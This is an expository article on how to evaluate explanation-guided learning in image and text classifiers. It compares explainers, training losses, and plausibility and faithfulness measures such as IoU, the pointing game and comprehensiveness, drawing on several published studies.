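# Evaluating Explanation-Guided Learning: How to Judge Whether a Steered Model Reasons Better

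## What explanation-guided learning is and what its evaluation must show

Explanation-guided learning (EGL) trains neural networks on their explanations as well as their answers. An ordinary image classifier learns from pictures and labels. Under EGL, it is also shown which parts of each picture should matter, usually by an outline that a person drew, and is penalised when its explanation highlights other areas. Researchers who work on text often call EGL explanation regularisation. They hope to produce models that base their answers on evidence an expert would accept, and that therefore keep working when the data change. Checking whether training achieved this takes more than one kind of measurement, and the measurements often disagree.

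For *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020), Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues cut discs from sugar beet leaves, some healthy and some inoculated with the fungus that causes Cercospora leaf spot. They laid the discs on agar (a nutrient gel) and imaged them with a camera that records many wavelengths per pixel. A convolutional network, the usual type of network for images, told the two groups apart with 99% balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on the two classes. This seemed suspiciously high, since only about half of the inoculated samples had visible symptoms. Heat maps of the regions that mattered to the network highlighted the agar for inoculated discs, even where the leaf had obvious spots. The agar did reflect light differently in the two groups, so the network had found a cue that worked in this laboratory but that no biologist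 would accept as a basis for diagnosis.

To correct it, the team made a mask of the non-leaf regions in each image and retrained the network from the same starting weights, with a penalty on sensitivity to those regions. The heat maps moved onto the leaf, often onto the disease spots. Accuracy fell to 95%. Since no test images without the agar cue existed, the team overwrote the background of the test images with an average colour. When they used the average over whole training images, the original network dropped to 50%, which is chance, and the corrected one scored 82%. When they used the average over only the non-leaf regions, the original scored 81% and the corrected one 87%. The corrected network did better both times, but by 32 points with one colour and 6 with the other, so the size of the improvement is much less certain than its direction. On plain colour versions of the same images,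 some of the network's decisions still rested on the background at every penalty weight the team tried, from 0.1 to 1,000.

### Three explainers

An explainer is the method that computes the heat map. Its output, a score for every pixel, region or word, is the model explanation. The human explanation is the set of features that a person marks as the reason for the label. Three explainers appear often in this literature.

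The input gradient is the derivative of the model's output with respect to each input feature, so it measures how much the predicted probability would change if one pixel changed very slightly. It takes about as much computation as a prediction. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) note in *Right for the Right Reasons* that far from the boundary between two classes, the gradient can be close to zero for every feature, including those that matter.

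For the leaves, Schramowski and colleagues used Grad-CAM, an explainer introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016). It works on the network's final convolutional layer, which holds a stack of coarse maps, each responding to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the chosen class's score over each map and uses that average as the map's weight. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. The result is one blurry heat map that can be stretched to the size of the image.

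Attention weights are the proportions in which a layer of a Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, mixes information from each word into its output. Reading them as relevance scores takes almost no extra work. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, note that the evidence on whether attention weights indicate relevance is conflicting, and that the top layer's weights describe only that layer.

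### The training objective

Gao, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Going Beyond XAI*, a survey of the field, write the general objective of EGL as

$$\min\; L_{\text{Pred}}\big(f(X),Y\big)\;+\;\alpha\,L_{\text{Exp}}\big(g(f,\langle X,Y\rangle),\hat{M}\big)\;+\;\beta\,\Omega\big(g(f,\langle X,Y\rangle)\big)$$

Here *f* is the model, *X* the inputs and *Y* their labels. The first term is the usual label loss. In the explanation loss, *g* is the explainer, *M̂* is the human explanation, and *L*<sub>Exp</sub> measures the distance between the output of *g* and *M̂*. The last term, explanation regularisation in the narrow sense, uses no human explanation. Instead, Ω favours explanations with some general property, such as giving only a few features high scores. The constants α and β set the weight of the two extra terms relative to the label loss.

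A method may leave out either of the extra terms. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) sorts recent work into methods that learn from human masks and methods that need no annotation. The latter may, for example, require the explanation and prediction to stay consistent when parts of the input are removed. Human masks are expensive to draw, but without them a method may settle on regions that mean nothing to a person.

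The optimiser has to differentiate through *g* at every training step, which rules out explainers that are slow or have no usable derivative. The explainer used in the loss is called the guided explainer. Any other explainer can still be used afterwards as a check, and is then called a non-guided explainer.

The loss of Ross and colleagues from 2017 is an early version and still the easiest to follow:

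$$L=-\sum_{n,k}y_{nk}\log\hat{y}_{nk}+\lambda_1\sum_{n,d}A_{nd}\Big(\sum_{k}\frac{\partial\log\hat{y}_{nk}}{\partial x_{nd}}\Big)^{2}+\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^{2}$$

The index *n* runs over the training examples, *d* over the input features and *k* over the classes. The label *y*<sub>nk</sub> is 1 if example *n* belongs to class *k* and 0 otherwise, and *ŷ*<sub>nk</sub> is the model's predicted probability for that class, so the first sum is ordinary cross-entropy ("right answers"). In the second sum ("right reasons"), *x*<sub>nd</sub> is feature *d* of example *n*, and *A*<sub>nd</sub> is 1 if the annotator considers that feature irrelevant for that example and 0 otherwise. The derivative is the input gradient, which is taken on the log probabilities and summed over classes because this gave slightly more stable results. The last sum is weight decay on the network's parameters θ and is separate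 from Ω above.

Suppose an image had two pixels, one of leaf with a gradient of 0.5 and one of agar with a gradient of 2. The mask is 0 on the leaf and 1 on the agar, so the penalty is λ<sub>1</sub> × (0 + 2²) = 4λ<sub>1</sub>. The leaf's gradient adds nothing to the penalty, so the optimiser can lower the penalty only by making the output less sensitive to the agar.

*A* marks what the model should ignore. Gao and colleagues restate the loss with *M̂* in place of *A* and describe *M̂* as the ground-truth explanation. Taken literally, that version would penalize the model for using the right features, so *M̂* has to be read as the complement of the human explanation. Ross and colleagues shrink irrelevant gradients rather than enlarge relevant ones because relevant gradients should be small far from the class boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be elsewhere. They recommend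 setting λ<sub>1</sub> so that the "right answers" and "right reasons" terms have about the same magnitude, which meant a value of 1,000 in most of their experiments. Schramowski and colleagues kept the structure of the loss but took the derivative with respect to the final convolutional layer, so that the penalty acts on the quantities Grad-CAM uses to build its map.

If *A* is all zeros, the penalty is zero. If it is all ones, the loss shrinks every gradient and contains no human knowledge. Ross and colleagues mention earlier work which found that shrinking all gradients can improve generalisation. So if accuracy rises after training with masks, the shrinking alone could be the cause, regardless of what the annotators marked.

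### Why neither accuracy nor the heat map is enough

Ross and colleagues built a small dataset of 5-by-5 colour images in which either of two rules separates the classes perfectly. In one class, the four corner pixels share a colour and the three top-middle pixels all differ in colour; in the other class, neither is true. Their network learned the corner rule every time they restarted training, but switched to the top-middle rule when they penalised gradients in the corners. Testing on in-distribution data, meaning images drawn in the same way as the training images, can't show which rule a network learned.

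In-distribution accuracy may even favour the worse model when the data contain a misleading cue. Ross and colleagues put a small grey square into a random corner of each image in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The shade of the square depended on the digit in training and was random at test. (A cue like this, tied to the label in training but not at test, is a planted cue.) Their network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images and 55% on the test images, against 98% and 96% without the squares. When they masked the squares with the loss above, test accuracy returned to the level of the clean dataset. Had the test images kept the link between shade and digit, the misled network would presumably have scored very well on them. Similarly, correcting the leaf classifier lowered its accuracy on ordinary test data by four points. The problem also affects how researchers tune EGL.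 Ross and colleagues warn against picking λ<sub>1</sub> by validation accuracy when the validation images share the cue, because this favours models that rely on the cue, which the penalty is meant to prevent.

A model's reliance, meaning what its output in fact depends on, can't be read directly from the network. An explainer estimates it, and the estimate can be wrong. Ross and colleagues' premise is that if explanations faithfully describe the model's behaviour, then constraining them should change the behaviour. Training can make explanations less faithful, because an optimiser can lower an explanation loss by changing only the part of the computation that the explainer uses, instead of what the output depends on. Schramowski and colleagues chose their penalty weight by looking at the resulting heat maps, so for their network the maps are poor evidence of success, and the overwritten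 backgrounds are much better evidence. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) similarly calls many popular explainers bad proxies for model behaviour, and uses extra test sets, built on the same classification rules, to find out which reasons a model learned.

### Four claims that an evaluation may support

A paper reporting that EGL "improved the model's reasoning" may have shown that the explanation became more plausible, that the explanation is faithful, that the model's reliance on particular features changed, or that the model generalises better. These four results are easy to confuse, and none of them guarantees another.

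*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans. In EGL it usually means overlap with the human explanation. Schramowski and colleagues showed 106 people the same sequence of predictions from a simulated learner. One group saw explanations that settled on the correct rule, another saw explanations that settled on a wrong rule, and a third saw no explanations. Trust was significantly lower in the group that saw the wrong rule than in either of the others. If a training method corrected only the heat map and the model still used the wrong rule, users would have no sign of the problem. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending together with its explanation, and they think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there.

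Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what the model's output depends on. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should treat it as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies the model and so will be wrong for some inputs. Ferreira and colleagues report a case where plausibility rose with little evidence that faithfulness did. They trained a classifier to sort film-review sentences into positive and negative, with a loss that pulled top-layer attention towards the words in the human explanation. On a scale where 100 means that every such word ranks above every other word, the attention map's agreement with the human explanation rose from 35.6 to 78.6. Agreement changed much less for two non-guided explainers that trace contributions through all the layers. DecompX went from 58.5 to 58.4, and ALTI from 59.0 to 64.5. If the model had come to depend on the human-marked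 words, their scores should have risen much more, so the training probably changed the top layer and left the rest of the computation mostly alone.

An explanation can be faithful even when the model it describes is bad. The first heat maps of the leaf classifier were useful because they correctly showed its reliance on the agar. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, found this in a controlled setting, where they pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and planted cues such as a coloured patch in one corner. Before any EGL, explanations could score very high on faithfulness because they pointed at the patch, which was what the model used. A high faithfulness score therefore doesn't show whether the model's reliance has shifted to the right features.

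Changing what a model relies on may not make it generalise better. Ferreira and colleagues also ran a stricter version of their training, which kept the explanation loss below a fixed bound and guided an explainer that combines attention across all layers. This time the scores of the non-guided explainers rose as well (ALTI from 59.0 to 87.9), which is decent though indirect evidence that the classifier had come to depend on the human-marked words. But its F1 score, a measure of classification quality, fell from 94.4 to 91.1 on in-distribution test sentences and from 83.9 to 81.4 on shifted data, in this case Amazon reviews from a different source than the training set. One plausible reason is that human explanations are incomplete. Gao and colleagues list missing features among the common faults of annotations, and a model that may use only the marked words loses whatever the annotator skipped.

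Better generalisation doesn't establish the other claims either. The attention-guided classifier, whose reliance had apparently hardly changed, did slightly better than the baseline on shifted data, scoring 93.1 against 91.0 on full-length film reviews. The gain is smaller than the spread between the baseline's training runs, and it seems to come mostly from having fewer bad runs. In a clearer case, Dembinsky and colleagues computed a mask of each piece of clothing from pixel brightness and used it to blank out the background in extra training images, without constraining any explanation. Where the background matched the clothing class in 95% of training images, this improved accuracy on test images with random backgrounds and shifted reliance towards the clothing, but the faithfulness score fell for all six explainers they tried.

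### How the survey sorts the measures

Gao and colleagues divide the measures for judging explanations in EGL into faithfulness and alignment, where alignment is their word for what this literature elsewhere calls plausibility. They add the ordinary performance scores as a separate group. Set against the four claims, their categories look like this:

| Measures in the survey | What the evaluator compares | Claim it can support |
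|---|---|---|
| Alignment: case studies, user studies, overlap with human annotations | The explanation with human marks or human opinion | More plausible explanation |
| Faithfulness: removing or inserting important features, adversarial tests, consistency across similar inputs | The explanation with the model's behaviour | Faithful explanation |
| General performance: accuracy, AUC, F1 | The model's answers with the labels | Better generalisation, if the test data are shifted |
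| No category | The model's answers with and without a suspect cue | Changed reliance |

The best-known faithfulness measures are comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is how much the predicted probability falls when the features highlighted in the explanation are removed, and sufficiency is how much it falls when only those features are kept.

The survey confuses faithfulness with plausibility in one example, where it judges a medical model's explanation by its agreement with the medical knowledge and diagnostic reasoning of human experts. If the model diagnoses from a scanner artefact, a faithful explanation should reveal that, even though radiologists would disagree with the reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg reject such tests on principle because people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful. If they already understood the model, they would not need the explanation.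 Jacovi and Goldberg also reject tests that use human gold labels, since an explanation has to account for the model's mistakes too.

They are equally wary of inferring faithfulness from how well people work with a system. They imagine a text classifier whose heat map highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking maps and make better decisions, even though no map reflected how the classifier reached its answer. The survey is therefore right to put user studies under alignment.

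The empty category in the last row is the larger gap. Removing features in the order that an explanation ranks them does test the model, but the resulting score evaluates the explanation, so an explanation that correctly ranks the agar first will score well. Measuring reliance requires changing a feature that the evaluator chose beforehand, regardless of what the heat map shows. Schramowski and colleagues did this by painting over the agar, and Dembinsky and colleagues do it by testing models on images that contain only the clothing or only the planted cue.

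## Measuring agreement with human explanations

Plausibility is the easiest of the four claims to test, because once a person has marked the evidence in a set of images, a program can compare those marks with the heat maps of any number of models. But the result depends on choices that are easy to overlook. A heat map gives every pixel a continuous score, while most human masks only mark each pixel as evidence or not, so an evaluator has to either convert the heat map into the same kind of mask or use a measure that works directly on scores or rankings.

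### Comparing two masks

To turn a heat map into a mask, the evaluator keeps every pixel that scores above some threshold. Let *H* be the set of pixels in the human mask and *S* the set that remains of the model's map. The usual measures are

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|H\cap S|}{|H\cup S|}\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{|H\cap S|}{|S|}\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|H\cap S|}{|H|}\qquad F1=\frac{2\,|H\cap S|}{|H|+|S|}$$

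Intersection over union (IoU) is the overlap as a share of all pixels in either mask. Precision is the share of the model's pixels that the person also marked, and recall is the share of the person's pixels that the model's map covers. F1, also called the Dice coefficient for masks, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

Suppose a person marks 20 pixels, the model's map has 30 pixels after thresholding, and 15 pixels are in both. The two masks together cover 20 + 30 − 15 = 35 pixels, so IoU is 15/35 = 0.43. Precision is 15/30 = 0.50, recall is 15/20 = 0.75, and F1 is 30/50 = 0.60.

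For a single map, F1 contains no information that IoU lacks. Adding |*H*| and |*S*| counts the overlap twice, so the sum equals the union plus the intersection, and dividing through by the union gives

$$F1=\frac{2\,|H\cap S|}{|H\cup S|+|H\cap S|}=\frac{2\,\text{IoU}}{1+\text{IoU}}$$

An IoU of 0.43 gives an F1 of 0.86/1.43 = 0.60, as before. Because F1 always rises with IoU, the two measures rank any pair of maps in the same order, but their averages over several images can rank two models differently. Suppose model A has an IoU of 0.5 on each of two images, and model B has 0.1 on one and 1.0 on the other. B then has the higher mean IoU (0.55 against 0.50), but A has the higher mean F1 (0.67 against 0.59).

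The identity can also be used to check published tables. *RES* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents an EGL method for imprecise human masks. For an ordinary network that classifies the gender of people in photographs, it reports an IoU of 13.7% and an F1 of 47.8%. If both are averages over the same pairs of masks, this is impossible, because the curve 2*x*/(1 + *x*) flattens as *x* rises, so the mean F1 can't exceed the value that the formula gives for the mean IoU, here 24.1%. The figures don't match the formula because the paper's precision, recall and F1 also count how well the map avoids regions that annotators marked as unimportant. That is reasonable to measure, but the resulting F1 can't be compared with one computed from the formula.

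Thresholds matter at least as much as the choice of measure. Here is the same example with a stricter and a looser threshold on the same heat map:

| Threshold | Pixels in the model's map | Overlap | IoU | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10 | 9 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Middle | 30 | 15 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Loose | 60 | 20 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

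The strict and middle thresholds give the same IoU, although nearly everything the map highlights at the strict threshold is on the human mask, and half of what it highlights at the middle threshold is background. Only precision and recall show the difference. Precision is probably the more interesting of the two in EGL, where the aim is usually to stop the model from relying on the background.

Researchers have no agreed way to set the threshold. *RES* divides each heat map by its highest value and cuts it at 0.5, so a single very bright pixel can shrink the whole mask. An evaluator who tries several thresholds and reports the best result for each method will also get higher scores than one who fixes the threshold beforehand.

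Large objects are easier to match than small ones. Shifting a 4-by-4 mask one pixel to the side gives it an IoU of 0.60 with the original, while the same shift gives a 16-by-16 mask an IoU of 0.88. A map that highlights the entire image has an IoU equal to the object's share of the image, which is 0.2 if the object fills a fifth of the frame and 0.8 if it fills four fifths. A difference in mean IoU between two datasets may therefore reflect only a difference in how much of the frame the objects fill.

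### Scoring without a threshold

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, a 2016 paper on heat maps for crowded scenes, introduced the pointing game, which records a hit if the highest-scoring pixel in the map lies on the object. This avoids most post-processing, so it allows a fairer comparison between kinds of heat map that look very different. *There and Back Again* (2020) describes a version that computes a map for every class of object in the image and averages accuracy over classes, so that rare classes count as much as common ones. This version also records a hit if the pixel is within 15 pixels of the object, which can be lenient when the object is small.

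The energy-based pointing game uses the whole map instead of its peak. It is the share of the total score that falls inside the human mask:

$$\text{EPG}=\frac{\sum_{i\in H}s_i}{\sum_{i}s_i}$$

where *s*<sub>i</sub> is the non-negative score of pixel *i*. If the scores add up to 10 and the pixels inside the mask account for 7, the result is 0.7. Unlike IoU, it doesn't require the map to cover the object. A map that puts everything on one ear of a cat scores a perfect 1, which seems right if an ear is enough to recognise a cat. Size still has an effect, however. With a uniform map the energy score equals the mask's share of the image, and so does the hit rate of a pixel picked at random.

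Other measures use the explainer's ranking of the features. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen feature inside the human explanation ranks above a randomly chosen feature outside it. Average precision is the mean of the precision values calculated at each human-marked feature's position in the ranking. Suppose a five-word sentence has two marked words, and an explainer ranks them first and fourth. The first marked word ranks above all three unmarked words and the second ranks above one, so AUC is 4/6 = 0.67. Precision is 1/1 at the first marked word and 2/4 at the second, so average precision is 0.75.

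If the same two marked words, still ranked first and fourth, appear in a text of 100 words, average precision remains 0.75 but AUC rises to 0.99, because AUC counts the many irrelevant words ranked below them. When human explanations are short and texts are long, AUC can be close to 1 even if half of the top-ranked words, the ones a user would read, are irrelevant. A random ranking has an expected AUC of 0.5 for either text, while its expected average precision depends on the share of marked words.

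Rank correlation requires human explanations with degrees of importance. The evaluator ranks the features by human importance and by model score, then correlates the two rankings. A yes-or-no mask leaves almost all features tied, so rank correlation works best when several people have marked each image. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021) asked ten people per image to circle the areas that explain the object, and weighted each pixel by how many people chose it. They used a simpler measure than rank correlation, the mean absolute difference per pixel between the rescaled model and human maps. This measure needs no threshold and keeps the gradations in both maps.

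### From single images to a score for the model

All of these measures grade one explanation at a time. *Explanation Alignment*, by Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, scores the whole model by computing IoU or the pointing game on every image in a dataset and taking the mean. Under the pointing game, this mean is the share of images whose top pixel falls in the human region. The paper proposes reporting the score next to accuracy, as a sign of how often a model decides for the right reasons.

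They first tried it on a planted cue, a 5-by-5 coloured square in the corner of MNIST digits. One network learned from images in which the colour gave away the digit, and another from images with random colours. On test images that kept the link between colour and digit, both did well, with accuracies of 99.6% and 98.1%. Their heat maps, made from input gradients, were very different:

| Measure | Trained with the colour cue | Trained with random colours |
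|---|---|---|
| Top pixel on the digit | 4.8% | 69.9% |
| Top pixel on the coloured square | 93.7% | 0.0% |
| Mean IoU with the digit | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Accuracy once colours are random | 46.1% | 98.1% |

The last row gives the strongest reason to trust the others, because it shows independently that the first network depended on the square. The table also shows that a good model can have a low IoU. The second network had no colour cue to use and classified almost every digit correctly, but its mean IoU was only 0.29. An IoU like that is hard to interpret without a comparison.

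A second experiment trained networks to tell whether a person is smiling, using CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. Bang and colleagues selected training images so that smiling went with black hair and not smiling with blond hair, at a ratio of 100 to 1. The resulting network was right 93.6% of the time on test images with a similar but weaker bias, and 66.2% on balanced ones. Its Grad-CAM peak never fell on the mouth. A network trained on balanced images scored about 92% on both test sets, and its peak fell on the mouth in 26.3% of images.

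A heat map can't establish their conclusion that the biased network never relies on the mouth. The network's 66.2% accuracy on balanced images is well above chance, so it must have used some evidence of smiling, and Grad-CAM doesn't establish where that evidence was. The drop from 93.6% is good evidence that the network relied on hair. The low alignment score is a reason to look for this kind of problem, and nobody needs to suspect hair in advance to use it.

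A low score can be misleading. In the same work, Bang and colleagues trained three more networks on the balanced faces, all 92% or 93% accurate, and compared their Grad-CAM maps with five facial regions. The peak fell on the mouth in 84% of images for the first network, 0.2% for the second and 39% for the third. The second network's peak was on the nose more than half of the time. Scored against a mouth mask alone, this network would look as bad as the one that had learned hair colour, even though hair and smiling were not linked in its training images. Smiling also changes the cheeks and the area around the nose, so its map may be sensible. Bang and colleagues therefore recommend scoring a model against every region that a person could reasonably use. When they used all of the skin as the human region, however, the peak fell inside it more than 99% of the time for all three networks, so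 that measure is of little use for judging any of them.

Finally, they scored 195 ordinary ImageNet classifiers against the dataset's bounding boxes. IoU and the pointing game ranked the models in a similar order (a rank correlation of 0.90), so the choice between them matters less than the choice of explainer. Mean IoU ranged from 0 to 0.2 with input gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM, which they ran on the 150 models that have convolutional layers. They set the threshold at 0.5 for Grad-CAM. For gradients, they set it at one standard deviation above the mean, because the mean gave maps that were too broad and two standard deviations above it gave maps that were too narrow. Transformers scored lower than convolutional networks, but the gap doesn't show that they reason worse, because their gradient maps consist of rectangular patches. These patches appear because a Transformer cuts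 the image into patches before processing it.

Higher accuracy often did not come with higher alignment. A small MobileNet with 63% accuracy had a mean IoU of 0.13 and a pointing score of 0.78, against 0.07 and 0.45 for a ResNeSt model with 85% accuracy. The MobileNet's maps were less focused, and Bang and colleagues suspect that it scored well because ImageNet's boxes tend to be large. They also found no correlation between a model's alignment on ImageNet and how well its features transferred to CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures, with one training example per class. They note that CIFAR-100 pictures typically contain a single object, so a model may not need to locate it. Still, the experiment directly tested whether models with more human-like heat maps generalise better, and it found no evidence that they do.

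For EGL, the safest use of such a score is to compare the same architecture before and after training, with the same explainer, threshold and masks. This removes most of the confounders in the ImageNet comparison, but training could still have raised the score without changing what the model relies on.

### Choosing examples and asking people

Many EGL papers also include a case study, which shows a few heat maps side by side. The survey by Gao and colleagues describes this as selecting some instances and examining their explanations qualitatively, and warns that the conclusions tend to be subjective. A paper's authors choose which images to print after seeing the maps, and they also decide what counts as a good map.

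The case study in *RES* has eight images, four for each of two tasks. In an image of a dog and a person, the network trained without EGL highlighted the space between them, while the one trained with the new method highlighted the person's face. This looks like a clear improvement. Two other images come from a task in which the network tells nature scenes from urban ones. The new method highlighted a wild animal where the other networks highlighted the surface of the water, and wildflowers where they highlighted the grass. Gao, Sun and colleagues count both as improvements and argue that the network should generalise better as a result, even though the predictions could be correct either way. But water and grass are good evidence that a scene is natural, and the dataset's nature categories include ponds, waterfalls and wild fields. A reader who accepts the animal as the better reason is agreeing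 with the annotators' taste. Eight chosen images also can't show how common either pattern is. A random sample, fixed before anyone looked at the maps, would have given at least some indication.

In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) warn that developers who inspect their own system are prone to confirmation bias. When a heat map highlights a bird, even an impartial viewer can't tell from the map whether the model used the bird or the explainer highlighted it by mistake.

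In user studies, people other than the researchers judge the model's explanations. According to the survey, these studies typically measure "user-perceived understandability" by showing participants the highlighted features and asking them to rate how likely those features are to lead to the correct label. A high rating means that participants see the features as a good reason for the right answer. It doesn't establish that the model used those features or that a participant could predict what the model will do next.

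In the user study in *RES*, three people rated heat maps from the test images of both tasks, for five versions of the network, on a five-point scale with written definitions. "Excellent" meant that the map showed the relevant area very clearly and nothing irrelevant, "fair" that the relevant area was partly visible and irrelevant areas clearly visible, and "inferior" that only irrelevant areas were visible. The network without EGL received a mean rating of 3.79. GRADIA and HAICS, two earlier EGL methods that treat the human masks as correct, received 3.92 and 3.95. The two versions of the new method received 4.40 and 4.35. Because the ratings were not normally distributed, the study used a Kruskal-Wallis test, which compares groups by ranks, and obtained a *p* value of about 10<sup>−50</sup>. Pairwise tests found significant differences between all pairs except GRADIA and HAICS, and the two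 new versions.

The improvement over the ordinary network is about 0.6 points on a five-point scale, so the tiny *p* value mostly reflects the large number of rated maps. With only three raters, we can't infer from it how well a fourth would agree with them. The raters also judged by eye roughly what IoU measures by counting, so the study supports the claim that the new maps look more like what people expect, but adds little evidence beyond the measured overlap. The ordinary network's maps were rated close to "good" even though their IoU with the human masks was only 14% on one task and 39% on the other.

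Mohseni, Block and Ragan found similar leniency when they directly compared ratings with measured overlap. They asked 200 people recruited online to rate, from 1 to 10, "how good" the AI was at explaining the object in Grad-CAM maps of cats and dogs. The correlation between ratings and agreement with the ten-person masks was 0.43, compared with 0.27 for exact outlines of the whole animal. No map was rated below 3, though several scored below 0.3 on both objective measures. Those maps tended to highlight just one animal in an image with several.

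Raters' scores also tracked missing parts of the animal much more closely than highlighted background. This is a problem for evaluating EGL by ratings, because the main aim of the training is often to remove the background from the explanation, and raters are most likely to overlook that change. The look of the map also affected ratings. Participants rated maps from LIME, an explainer that highlights blocky patches, lower than the smooth maps of Grad-CAM, and the measured errors didn't account for the difference. A study that compares two training methods should therefore use the same explainer for both.

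Better studies give participants a task. *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* (Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim, 2022) measured both how well users performed and how truthful and helpful they found the explanations. Such evidence was slow to appear for EGL. *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), which presented a tool for correcting a network's heat maps, observed that nobody had yet tested EGL techniques with people using them in their own workflow.

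### Whether a mask records human reasons

Every measure in this section treats the human explanation as correct. But that explanation is often a mask marking where the object is, and people may recognise the object by something else. Bang and colleagues take their ImageNet regions from bounding boxes drawn to locate objects, and their MNIST regions from pixel brightness, so neither set of regions comes from asking people for their reasons.

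People who are asked for reasons mark smaller regions than the outline of the object. In the images that Mohseni, Block and Ragan collected, annotators of living things favoured the face, whereas an outline gives equal weight to the face, flank and tail. Scores against the human annotations and scores against the outlines were highly correlated (0.90) but differed systematically. A model that recognises cats by their faces would have lower recall against the outline, even though it relies on roughly the same region as people do.

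The wording of the request also matters. For an earlier benchmark, Mohseni and Ragan (2018), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning*, asked ten people to circle the area most important for recognising an object, or the part without which they couldn't recognise it. These can differ, since a zebra's head may be the most important part even if the stripes on its body are enough to recognise it. At the other extreme, *Evaluation of Explanation Methods of AI* (2022) uses maps of where people looked when viewing a picture freely, with no object to find. It argues that these first, involuntary glances can serve as the ground truth for visual recognition. They do show what catches the eye, but a bright sign in the background can do that without helping anyone recognise the dog in front of it.

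Both of Mohseni's benchmarks also trim each annotation to the exact outline of the object, to remove the effect of shaky hands. This also removes any context that an annotator marked on purpose. People do use context, for example when they recognise a blurry shape on a road as a car. After trimming, a model that does the same can only lose points for it. In the 2018 benchmark, LIME maps for a standard image classifier had a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 0.58. Mohseni and Ragan attributed the low precision to LIME highlighting irrelevant regions, but LIME may have been accurate if the classifier did use those regions.

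Even if everyone agreed on what to mark, the marks would contain errors. Gao, Sun and colleagues illustrate common errors with a photograph labelled "wild nature". The annotator's hand-drawn line cuts off the edges of some wildflowers and misses one flower altogether. The researchers note that people usually stop once they have marked enough to convince someone of the label, without searching for every relevant region.

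*RES* argues that training can allow for these errors. Its loss ignores discrepancies below a set tolerance, blurs the edges of the human mask so that pixels just outside it still count a little, and leaves out pixels that the annotator marked neither as important nor as unimportant. With 100 annotated training images on the gender task, this loss raised accuracy from 68.4% to 71.3%, compared with 70.0% for GRADIA and 69.3% for HAICS. With only 10 or 20 training images, GRADIA and HAICS did worse than the network without EGL, while the tolerant loss still helped. Imperfect masks can evidently be useful, and how much damage their errors do depends on the loss. But the experiment didn't include exact masks or meaningless ones, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from what the annotators marked. The paper's theorem on generalisation doesn't settle this either, because its bound would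 hold equally well for random masks.

A training loss that tolerates errors in the training masks doesn't fix errors in the test masks. Annotators drew the test masks in *RES* with the same interface as the training masks, so if they skip flowers in training images, they probably skip them in test images too. A network that correctly highlights a skipped flower then gets a lower IoU than one that has learned to skip flowers as the annotators do.

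Using several annotators makes such errors visible. *MAGI* (2023) uses medical images annotated by several people and infers during training which annotations came from which annotator, instead of treating them all as one mask. For evaluation, *Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence* (2026) provides masks from three experts for 1,327 test cases and two ways to combine them, a strict majority vote and a version that accounts for ambiguous areas. Researchers can also use such data to measure how well the annotators agree with each other. If two experts' masks overlap with an IoU of 0.6, a model that reaches 0.6 against either of them agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other. A higher score may only mean that the model has learned one expert's way of drawing.

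## Measuring whether an explanation is true of the model

Agreement with a human mask doesn't show whether the model used the highlighted evidence, so a test of faithfulness has to involve the model. Evaluators usually alter the highlighted parts of the input and record how the output changes.

Dembinsky and colleagues separate tests of plausibility from tests of faithfulness in their review of explanation metrics. They sort the metrics into 41 groups and classify them by seven desirable properties: parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity (the nearest equivalent of faithfulness), continuity, consistency and efficiency. They also note that checking faithfulness directly would require the model's true reasoning as a reference, which nobody has. Faithfulness metrics are therefore indirect, and a model can score well on them for reasons unrelated to faithfulness.

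### Removing the highlighted features

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets with human-marked evidence, define comprehensiveness and sufficiency as

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=p(x)-p(x\setminus r)\qquad\text{sufficiency}=p(x)-p(r)$$

Here *p* is the probability of the class that the model predicted for the full input *x*, *r* is the set of highlighted features, and *x*∖*r* is the rest of the input. Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the highlighted features should lower *p*. Sufficiency should be close to zero, because those features alone should give nearly the same *p*. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a lower score is better, and some later papers reverse the sign so that higher is better.

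Suppose two models classify the same film review as positive:

| | Full review | Highlighted words removed | Highlighted words only | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Model B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Model B has perfect sufficiency because its prediction doesn't depend on any words in the review, including the highlighted ones. Its comprehensiveness of zero reveals the problem, so the two measures can only be interpreted together.

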